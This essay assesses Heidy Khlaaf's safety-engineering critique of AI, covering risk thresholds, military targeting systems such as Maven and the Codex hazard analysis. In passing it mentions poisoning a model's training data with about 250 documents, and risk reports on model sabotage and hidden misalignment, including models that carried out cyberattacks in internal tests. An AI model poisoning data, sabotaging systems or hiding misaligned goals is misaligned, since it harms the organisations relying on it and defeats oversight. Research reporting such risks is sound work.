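# Heidy Khlaaf's safety-engineering critique of AI: its influence and the objections to it

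## Khlaaf's argument and the engineering it rests on

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping technical systems from harming people, property or the environment. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and gather evidence that the design keeps the danger below an agreed level. Heidy Khlaaf, who comes from this discipline, argues that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted its vocabulary without its methods. She thinks AI used in weapons or critical infrastructure should meet the standards that already apply there.

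Khlaaf took her doctorate at University College London in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. Her biography at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, lists safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear plants, under standards such as IEC 61508 (safety-related electronics) and DO-178C (aviation software). According to the institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021 and led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. She later ran the AI assurance team at the security firm Trail of Bits, and has been AI Now's chief AI scientist since 2024.

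Two texts carry most of the argument. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, set out the engineering. Trail of Bits published that report in March 2023, but it reached the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026, so readers who find it there should expect examples from the time of GPT-3 and Bard. The politics came later, when Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, applied the same ideas to military AI; Sarah Myers West is a colleague at AI Now. Khlaaf still makes the case in much the same form, on the 2026 podcast series Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill* and in a WIRED article of 10 November 2026 that appears on AI Now Institute's *Press* page. It runs in five steps:

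1. Safety means the absence of harm, so a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still be unsafe.
2. Engineers can judge a system safe only for a stated use in stated conditions.
3. Society decides how much risk it will bear, and engineers then show that a system stays within the resulting limit.
4. AI companies do both jobs themselves.
5. They have also changed what "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" mean, which Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism".

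Much of the argument is ordinary safety engineering: harm can come from a system working as designed, an approval covers a particular use, and engineers must show that a system meets a limit fixed beforehand. The claim that society should set that limit is a political principle, though it has precedents in nuclear regulation. How AI companies behave and what they mean by their terms are factual matters that anyone can check against the companies' documents. Khlaaf and Myers West also make a political judgment about that behaviour. They hold that technologists have taken over a decision that belongs to the public, and that rule by technologists is a mark of autocracy.

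### Harm, intent and use

Khlaaf defines making a system safe as preventing it "from impacting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way". Many AI researchers instead use "safety" to mean alignment, or making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Khlaaf classes alignment as a kind of system requirement, an engineering term for a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the people who want it.

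Her example is a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane in time to turn. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. If the car makes its turn by cutting in and forcing the van behind to brake at twice that rate, it has met the first requirement but driven unsafely.

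Khlaaf argues that even if developers add "avoid harm" to a system's goals, somebody must still search for the harms nobody foresaw, because complex systems with well-meant specifications go on producing them. That seems right, and it shows that alignment is not enough for safety. But she also says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety at all, which the lane example does not establish. Her own definition includes harm from a system that fails to carry out its makers' intent, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would.

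A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. In Khlaaf's sample analysis, one hazard is a calculation error that puts a "not a number" value where a self-driving car's software expects a speed limit, so that the car accelerates out of control. Another is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images under-represent some groups of patients and which is therefore more likely to miss cancers on skin that is not white. Each entry names an application, without which the analyst could not identify the harm. The same gap in the training images would matter far less in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

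General-purpose models are therefore difficult to assess, because developers train them for many tasks rather than for one defined use. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Conditions of use matter too, since a driving system that is fit for a highway in clear weather may be unfit for city streets or a storm. Khlaaf therefore wants developers to state the conditions of use (the "operational design domain") and assessors to repeat the risk assessment for each intended application. She calls the evaluation of general-purpose models without such boundaries "intractable" because they have too many applications, and so too many risks, to examine.

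### How safe is safe enough

To judge whether a system is acceptable, an engineer needs more than a list of hazards; somebody must also have decided how much risk is bearable. Khlaaf and Myers West define risk tolerance as the amount of risk a society or individual will accept, and the risk threshold as the measured level above which someone must act. They trace both ideas to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr supported the use of atomic weapons against Japan and worked during an arms race. Khlaaf and Myers West stress this because, by their account, he still did not let the race determine how much danger the public should accept.

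In a 1976 paper with Richard Rudman and Chris Whipple, Starr separated describing risks from judging them. Analysts can work out causes, probabilities and the size of the harm. How much the harm matters depends on public values, so that decision is left to people who answer to the public.

Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. On an individual scale, each further day of disability counts for more than the last, so one person disabled for a year weighs more than 365 people disabled for a day each. On a societal scale, only the total matters, so the two cases weigh the same. Engineers now use the terms more narrowly. Individual risk is one person's yearly probability of death, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many. If a million people live around a plant, a hundred separate deaths every year and one accident per century that kills 10,000 both give the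 average resident an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, but they differ in societal risk.

In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed the same figure, 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, as an upper bound for nuclear power. He chose it because people already accept about that much risk in routine living. He wanted designers to aim much lower, to allow for errors in their estimates.

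Thresholds of this sort were less settled during the Cold War than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. In *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Solomon and Nelson (1982) compared about 90 criteria from the previous ten years and found little consensus. Proposals with equally plausible justifications often differed by orders of magnitude, and the choice among them was "highly subjective". Their compromise would have let a reactor add between 1 in a million and 1 in 50,000 to a person's yearly risk of death, which is 5 to 100 times stricter than Starr's upper bound. Meanwhile, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was licensing reactors on "reasonable assurance" of public safety and had not yet put a number on the phrase. This history doesn't refute the idea that public bodies should set the limit, but it suggests that nuclear power offers AI a precedent for a long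 public argument more than a number to copy. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves allow that such limits can take years or decades to establish.

Once a threshold exists, engineers turn it into demands on parts of the system. Many plants have safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown, that sit idle until something goes wrong and then have to work. A Safety Integrity Level (SIL) grades how rarely such a function may fail when called on. Khlaaf and Myers West give these values:

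| Level | Chance of failure when called on | Share of demands it must meet | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | more than 99.99% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure. At SIL 4, a shutdown may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands. If a dangerous surge in pressure occurs once a year, a SIL 4 shutdown will fail to stop one every 10,000 to 100,000 years on average.

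The threshold determines which row applies. Suppose an unprotected hazard has a 1 in 20 chance of killing a given worker each year, and the threshold is Starr's 1 in 10,000. The safety function must cut the risk by a factor of 500, which falls in SIL 2.

Engineers can estimate these probabilities for hardware by counting failures, since parts break at random and at known rates. Software fails through mistakes in its design, so developers of critical software work towards a SIL by using increasingly rigorous methods to build and check it. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that neither approach yet worked for machine learning. Engineers could not quantify a model's failures as they do for control systems, and many of their checking methods did not carry over, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. By her account, then, nobody could have placed a language model in any row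 of the table. She sees this as a fault in the models rather than in the scale. In *Beyond artificial safety*, a profile by the German research institute Oeko-Institut, she calls AI systems unsuitable for safety-critical work that demands precision.

Some people propose measuring AI against average human performance instead, arguing that AI is taking over human work. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this standard because models fail in ways that are unlike human error and harder to predict, so an equal average could hide quite different dangers. That is a good reason not to rely on the human average alone, but they exclude it from their analysis altogether, which is harder to defend. When a machine replaces a person, the public will presumably want to know whether more people get hurt with the machine or without it.

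### Companies as judges of their own risk

When Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in 2025, governments and international bodies had not agreed on a risk tolerance for AI. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations had set their own, citing a race with China and speculative catastrophes as grounds for adopting the technology quickly and accepting lower safety thresholds. Their evidence includes the companies' policies on dangerous models, which set aims such as that a model should not "cause large-scale catastrophe". The policies do not define a catastrophe or quantify that aim, so outsiders have no standard to measure a model against.

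Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Starr for their charge of autocracy. They read him as saying that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risks, and that putting technical experts in charge of the decision is a sign of autocracy. This applies fairly directly to companies that choose their own limits. They also cite his remark that autocracies and military organisations lean towards the societal scale while democracies mix the two scales, and they see American AI policy moving the same way. This second argument is weaker. If military organisations in general measure risk in totals, a democracy's armed forces will do so too, so finding the habit in military AI is little evidence about the form of government.

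A company acting where no law applies also differs from a regime that nobody can overrule, because a legislature can pass a law. Khlaaf and Myers West partly answer this by pointing out that the industry lobbies the people who would write it. They also argue that, in the case of the US Department of Government Efficiency, the promise that AI could run much of the federal government served to discredit career civil servants.

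Their complaint about vocabulary is easier to check. Khlaaf and Myers West define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in the environment where it will run. Regulators often base approvals on one. Writing a safety case matters as much as the finished document because it makes engineers trace how faults lead to harm; Khlaaf told Oeko-Institut that producing such structured documents is "a safety process in itself". The threshold comes first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reverses this order, with a robustness target "set based on a safety case". It also lists the safety case as a mitigation, although a safety case only argues that a danger is under control.

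The meaning of "red-teaming" has shifted in a similar way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf thinks this should be called boundary testing or stress testing, a respectable technique in which testers feed a system unusual inputs to find unknown ways it can fail. But unless the system has a stated use, testers have no context for deciding what counts as a hazard.

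Khlaaf and Myers West worry that an official responsible for a military system will read "safety case" in a supplier's document and assume the rigour the term implies in defence. They also think the new usage has made people take the word "safety" less seriously. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called instead for building things such as reliable power plants, which owe much of their reliability to safety engineering. The word "co-option" in the paper's title implies that companies changed the terms on purpose, but Khlaaf and Myers West allow that the weakening of safety principles may be inadvertent, and the definitions differ either way.

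Khlaaf's account of the proper methods has changed somewhat. In 2023 she wrote that two techniques from hardware safety were unsuitable for AI systems: failure modes and effects analysis, which examines the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to its causes. In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West name both among the established activities that red-teaming must not displace. The two positions are compatible if the techniques apply to the equipment around a model and not to the model itself, but they do not make that distinction.

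## Military AI: the reliability argument and its critics

Weapons exist to do harm, so safety in military engineering means sparing civilians and one's own forces while the weapon works as intended. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models fall well short of that standard. Her main concern is the decision support system, software that combines satellite images, intercepted messages and social media posts and recommends targets for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without that approval. The best-known American decision support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise objects in drone footage, and it now also uses Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic.

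### Commercial models in military systems

Khlaaf first set out the military case at length in *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), written with Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. They objected that the debate about AI and weapons had focused on whether a model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. That worry produced rules about the computing power used to train a model, and proposals to keep model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the public. Meanwhile, armies were using AI for surveillance and targeting, which the rules barely covered. For instance, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold almost no model then exceeded.

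Commercial models also bring personal data into military use. Developers train them on web pages and purchased records about ordinary people, and an adversary could use a model to profile those people or extract the records. Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks that check whether a given record was in the training data, recover the data itself, or train a copy of the model on its answers. These attacks can work through a model's ordinary outputs, so hiding the weights does not stop them. The paper therefore proposes extending limits on selling personal data to models trained on it.

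This threat seems to require models that are good at finding people, which is in slight tension with the reliability argument. The two are compatible if an army acts on a bad target list, because the people on it die whether or not they were correctly identified.

The supply chain is a separate problem. Military engineers must be able to trace every component of a system to its source, and nobody can do that for a model trained on much of the web and then adjusted using ratings from scattered contract workers. An attacker could plant documents online for developers to collect, or corrupt the ratings. In *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, a March 2026 PBS interview, Khlaaf cited Anthropic's finding that about 250 documents can change a model's behaviour. Redirecting a missile would be harder, since the flaw must also survive later training and be triggered by an input the military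 system actually receives. But a buyer who cannot trace the data has no good way to rule out such an attack.

*Mind the Gap* concludes that it "may be necessary" to separate military AI from commercial models. It acknowledges that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data, so separation would mainly help with tracing.

In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West also criticized how general-purpose AI models are tested. Military testers verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it does its job where it will operate. Their field testing moves from war games and simulation to exercises with live forces. Developers of general-purpose models rely more on benchmarks, which are sets of generic tasks such as puzzles. A good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model can identify a missile launcher in fog.

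Khlaaf and Myers West's chief example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose models in defence. They say it assessed broad capabilities instead of following established safety practice. It ended with the creation of an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They argue that proper military procedures would easily have exposed the risks, and that there are few details of the cell's test methods. The lack of detail supports the narrower charge that the Pentagon had not shown the models were fit for use, but the paper has no results showing whether they would have failed a proper test.

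### A fictional kill chain and its arithmetic

A kill chain is the sequence from gathering data to striking a target and assessing the result. In July 2026 AI Now and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account that divides the chain into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment.

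In the story, two invented countries are at war. Software scanning satellite images flags a disused community centre, and the army starts tracking every phone that enters it. An automated translator renders a text from one phone as "launching soon". The army's analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records link the phone to a man called Christo, and a scoring system rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. A drone then films people loading trucks, its software labels them military-aged males, and the analyst recommends an urgent strike.

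The project's stated purpose is "to demystify" military AI, and its scenario is a composite that follows no particular state's procedure. Khlaaf and Myers West had complained that companies keep their models secret and armies classify how they use them, and a composite helps get around that problem. The method works well for showing where an error can enter and how it may be treated as fact at the next stage. It cannot show how often that happens, or whether any real army combines these tools under a three-minute limit. Airwars says that advanced militaries use the technologies described, but the authors chose the sequence of failures.

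In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview about the project, Khlaaf described the algorithms as "chained together, each with their own pitfalls". Chaining stages compounds their errors. If each of six stages is right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 99% per stage, the figure is about 94%.

These results assume that errors at different stages are independent, that any one of them spoils the outcome and that nobody catches it later. If the errors are not independent, a chain of six stages, each 90% accurate, could be right anywhere from 40% of the time, if no two errors fall on the same case, to 90%, if every stage fails on the same cases. If the errors were independent but people caught half of them at each stage, the chain would be right about 74% of the time. Khlaaf herself described an error that someone caught, in which a model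 translating intercepted Arabic for the Israeli military confused "payment" with "payload" and put people on a target list.

Post-strike assessment also differs from the other stages because it happens after the strike and cannot affect it. If each of the five earlier stages is 90% accurate, their combined accuracy is 59%. An error in the assessment causes harm later, because an army that miscounts the dead loses the evidence that its earlier stages are failing. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians near a target from phone signals. It missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out.

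### What the accuracy figures measure

Khlaaf told PBS that the US Air Force had a targeting model "which they thought had 90% accuracy" but which managed only 25% in practice. In the original story, published by the news site Defense One in December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program trained to detect a single missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images from a different sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time. The 90% was the program's confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy that later fell. The case is good evidence for Khlaaf's claim that a system fit for one set of conditions may be unfit for another, but it is worth very little as an estimate of how accurate military AI is in general.

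Her figures for Maven need similar care. She told PBS that its accuracy falls as low as 30% in some situations and is 50% on average, "not far from flipping a coin". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert, where weather changes the landscape abruptly, and that snow, foliage and decoys hinder it. But the coin comparison only works for a choice between two equally likely answers, and software that must find and name one vehicle among many objects would score far below 50% by guessing.

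These figures are also for image recognition, from an investigation about two years old when she cited it, and Claude is a language model doing other work. Her case against language models rests more on translation errors and on research finding that models built for one task do it better than general ones. General models have improved a great deal since *Mind the Gap* cited that research, so someone would need to repeat the comparison on military tasks rather than rely on better scores in mathematics or coding.

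An accuracy figure cannot be converted directly into a Safety Integrity Level (SIL). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, whereas a SIL concerns how often a protective function fails when it is needed. If a model labels 990 military buildings and 10 schools all as military, it is 99% accurate, but as a safeguard for schools it has failed all ten times. Conversely, a detector that misses most tanks may pose little danger to civilians if it rarely mistakes anything else for a tank.

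Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers driving home; the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly and people mistook it for a threat. The incident would then fit Khlaaf's definition of safety, which includes harm from a system working as intended, better than her complaint about low accuracy.

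### The Iran war and the calls for oversight

Khlaaf's argument became part of a larger debate after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Summers (2026) describes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* how Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. On the first morning, American forces hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Artificial Bureaucracy's essay *Kill Chain* reports that the strike killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve, and that coverage quickly turned to whether Claude had chosen the school.

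The available evidence points to bad data. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the strike to faulty historical data, and Lawfare, a national security publication, also gives poor information as the likely cause. The software may still have contributed, because AI can amplify faulty intelligence that it did not create, as Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues. Khlaaf said in both interviews that the cause was unclear. She argued that this uncertainty is itself a problem, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible when nobody can say whether a recommendation came from AI.

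An American strike in Iraq in February 2024, which killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, supports that point better than Minab does. That month, US Central Command's chief technology officer said that AI had helped identify the targets of more than 85 strikes. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether his death came from one of those strikes. Khlaaf took this as an admission that the command does not record AI's role. One statement about one strike is not enough to show that, and Airwars also reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products that AI generates. Still, her remedy is easy to implement. She calls recording whether a recommendation came from AI "a trivial engineering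 feature", and investigators cannot do their work without such a record.

A news report on the use of AI in planning the war's air attacks, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, included lawmakers' calls for oversight and Khlaaf's remark that speed is "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting". In May and June 2026, five senators introduced bills on military AI, which Just Security counts among the first serious congressional efforts on the subject. A House bill followed in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, and would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI.

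In June, over 200 civil-society organisations led by Access Now and Amnesty International demanded that governments and companies immediately stop using AI in the kill chain, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. Khlaaf calls for less in her papers, mainly publicly agreed risk thresholds and adherence to existing military standards, though she told PBS that systems this inaccurate "shouldn't be near any sort of targeting at all".

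The House bill's second check would address Khlaaf's complaint that operators approve recommendations without corroborating them, but the resemblance does not show that the bill drew on her work. *Mind the Gap* cites an existing literature on "meaningful human control" of weapons, and Khlaaf and Myers West cite a 2024 Red Cross report for their point about compounding errors. The press coverage shows that journalists consult her as an expert, but it does not connect her to any particular rule.

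Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's case rested partly on unreliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Khlaaf told PBS that models too unreliable for those weapons are also too unreliable for decision support. Her conclusion follows only if the person approving a target adds little protection, since the same error is less dangerous when someone has a real chance to catch it.

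In the dispute, the Pentagon also used the term "supply-chain risk" very differently from Khlaaf. She fears that outsiders will corrupt a model through its training data. The Pentagon applied the label to a company that had refused to remove safeguards, a move Airwars calls punitive. The designation is therefore not evidence for her claims about corrupted models or poor accuracy.

### The comparison with human targeting

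People also bomb the wrong buildings, as they did long before Maven. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a blog post written soon after the Minab strike, Van Roo complains that nobody was asking whether AI might prevent the next one. On this view, AI-assisted targeting should be judged by whether it kills fewer civilians than the human process it replaces.

Khlaaf and Myers West do not compare AI systems with human performance, partly because machines fail in unfamiliar ways. They also point out that classic risk analysis dealt with systems such as reactors, which do work that people cannot. This argument does not apply to targeting, which people did before AI. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite research on self-driving cars in which misleading averages of human performance made unreliable systems look acceptable.

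Comparing AI with human analysts might even favour Khlaaf. Suppose analysts working by hand nominate 100 targets a week and get 5% wrong, while an AI-assisted team nominates 1,000 and gets 2% wrong. The second team makes fewer errors per target but strikes 20 wrong targets a week instead of 5. A defender of AI could reply that the larger campaign may end the war sooner, so a fair assessment has to count total harm as well as the error rate.

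Evidence of this kind is scarce. Shabibi, who also worked on the kill-chain project, examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that its early use reduced harm. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that civilian harm increased. But the military keeps secret how many strikes used the software in Iraq and Syria, and even a clear rise in harm after the software was introduced could have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules. The study still weakens the promise that AI would make targeting more humane, through a comparison that Khlaaf and Myers West leave out.

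### Human approval and the cost of delay

American commanders answer the reliability argument by saying that humans remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a clip that Democracy Now! played before interviewing Khlaaf. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports the same distinction between AI supporting a decision and controlling it.

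Khlaaf replies that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it (automation bias), and that time pressure makes this worse. She therefore calls the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. The speeds that officials advertise support her argument. According to Airwars, an American admiral said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour and that a 20-person team had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people divided those 1,000 decisions among themselves and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each. An Israeli intelligence source said of Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, that he would spend 20 seconds on each target and added no value "apart from being a stamp of approval".

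The caught translation error suggests that human approval can be meaningful, but a promise of it is worth little unless the person has time and some independent evidence to go on. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a related point to Congress in September. Summers accepts that the present form of oversight cannot work at machine speed and wants allied governments to redesign it and agree now on which judgments must stay human. One candidate is whether a lawful strike is wise, since it may still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force that carried it out.

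Checking takes time, however, and in that time a target may move or an enemy with fewer scruples may fire first. Lee (2026) reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the things AI improves. Khlaaf agrees that AI speeds up operations, but argues that unreliable equipment weakens an army by wasting missiles on civilian targets, and that defence standards require high reliability for this reason.

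That argument holds for a system that is wrong half the time. It does not settle whether a commander should use one that is slightly less accurate than the old process but a hundred times faster. Making that choice would require measuring the speed and accuracy of both. In some cases speed clearly matters more. Summers notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, within narrow limits that people set in advance. Khlaaf's principles can accommodate such a system because it has a stated use and stated limits, unlike a general-purpose model that recommends targets across a whole country.

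Steven Feldstein, who studies technology and conflict at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that the problem will spread quickly. He thinks AI targeting depends on infrastructure that few armies can acquire just by buying a model. If he is right, most governments have time to set standards before they field such systems, though the United States and Israel are already using them.

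## Company safety frameworks and whether traditional assurance can scale

Khlaaf helped to design an AI company's safety method before she criticised such methods from outside. At OpenAI she led the safety evaluation of Codex, the code-writing model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. This work is her most direct influence on company practice. It also bears on her later argument, because the team analysed Codex's hazards even though people could use it for almost any kind of programming.

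### The Codex hazard analysis

An ordinary hazard analysis draws on what engineers already know about how a system fails. Nobody knew enough about language models, so the team began by measuring what Codex could do. Codex handled two or three related variables well but struggled with four or more. It could not write correct code for processes that run at the same time, or program a whole system, such as an aircraft's.

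The team then looked for hazards from several sources, including applications, system design, the law, and alignment, which Khlaaf would later exclude from safety. Each hazard received a severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes a single death) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together these form a Hazard Risk Index, which determines what happens next:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
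|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
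| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

One hazard was that Codex, given buggy code, would continue with more bugs. It scored 2B, which is unacceptable. The team proposed tools that scan code for flaws, training to block malicious suggestions, and clearer documentation, and rescored the hazard at 2C. Another hazard, people using Codex to build weapons, scored 1E because the model was too weak to help much, and 3E once OpenAI limited how fast people could query it and how much supporting code it would write. The change is odd because it lowers the severity rating, and such limits make a weapon harder to build without making it less deadly.

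The method also fell short of what Khlaaf now asks of companies. The team often lacked the data for numerical probabilities and used words instead. The decision on a risk such as 2C belonged to OpenAI's upper management, whereas she now argues that the public should set the limit. Still, moving a hazard from "probable" to "occasional" changed who could accept it and whether work had to stop.

The AI Now Institute's biography of Khlaaf calls the framework "a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but gives no source. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, included a shorter hazard analysis in the hope that it would "encourage a norm" of such work in major research projects. Companies now routinely test a model's abilities and match safeguards to the results, which resembles the Codex team's first step, but they may have got the idea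 elsewhere. The rest of the method is harder to find in their work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised around threat models and claims about them, and its table of contents lists no risk index.

AI Now's own research also undercuts the biography. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that company frameworks have replaced established safety claims with assertions about capabilities. If the labs had adopted the Codex method as a whole, much of that complaint would be wrong. The evidence supports the smaller claim that Khlaaf brought structured hazard analysis to one leading company early on.

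### The frameworks in 2026

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. These policies rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a capability threshold leaves out how likely harm is and how much harm people will tolerate, so it is not a risk threshold.

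Anthropic says a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research if AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Khlaaf and Myers West found no numerical thresholds in the policies they read. But this one measures the speed of AI progress, so two companies could cross it on the same day and pose very different dangers if one were more careful than the other.

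Khlaaf and Myers West criticised Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google DeepMind's framework as it stood in April 2025, and both companies have since revised these documents. DeepMind's September 2025 revision calls for safety case reviews before external launches, to show that the company has reduced the risks to manageable levels. This returns the safety case to its usual role, so it no longer sets the target, but "manageable" is no more precise than "catastrophe" was.

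Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and promised reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the headings of the August report state its claims in words: expected harm from known misalignment is "low", severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and some catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The practice goes back to a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Readers can tell that the risk went up but not whether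 it doubled or grew a hundredfold, whereas one step on the Safety Integrity Level (SIL) scale is always a factor of ten.

Anthropic also still sets its own limits. It revised the new policy three times between February and May 2026, and the last revision changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Its stated reason, to track the threat better, may well be a good one, but the operator of a nuclear plant cannot rewrite the limit its own plant must meet. Anthropic has added a check by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions on the reviewers' access and on what a review must contain. These measures address the quality of the evidence, but not who decides how much risk is acceptable.

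Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that the structure of a safety case (claims, arguments and evidence) works for other kinds of reasoning, but engineers then call the result an assurance case. A company could address that part of the criticism by renaming its document, though it would still need a threshold.

Research on AI risk management has moved closer to Khlaaf's views, though it is hard to credit her with the change. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that a company first set a risk tolerance, then turn it into measurable thresholds for a model's abilities and safeguards. Khlaaf recommends the same order, but it is also standard practice in other industries, and the paper presents it as such. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) insists, as she does, that a safety case depends on context.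 It was published a month before the date on the DeepMind page that Khlaaf and Myers West cite, and Habli comes from the same engineering tradition as Khlaaf, so their common background explains the agreement at least as well as her influence does.

### Damage and probability in law

The wording of company safety frameworks matters more now that legislators have borrowed from them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

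California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, through certain kinds of conduct, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

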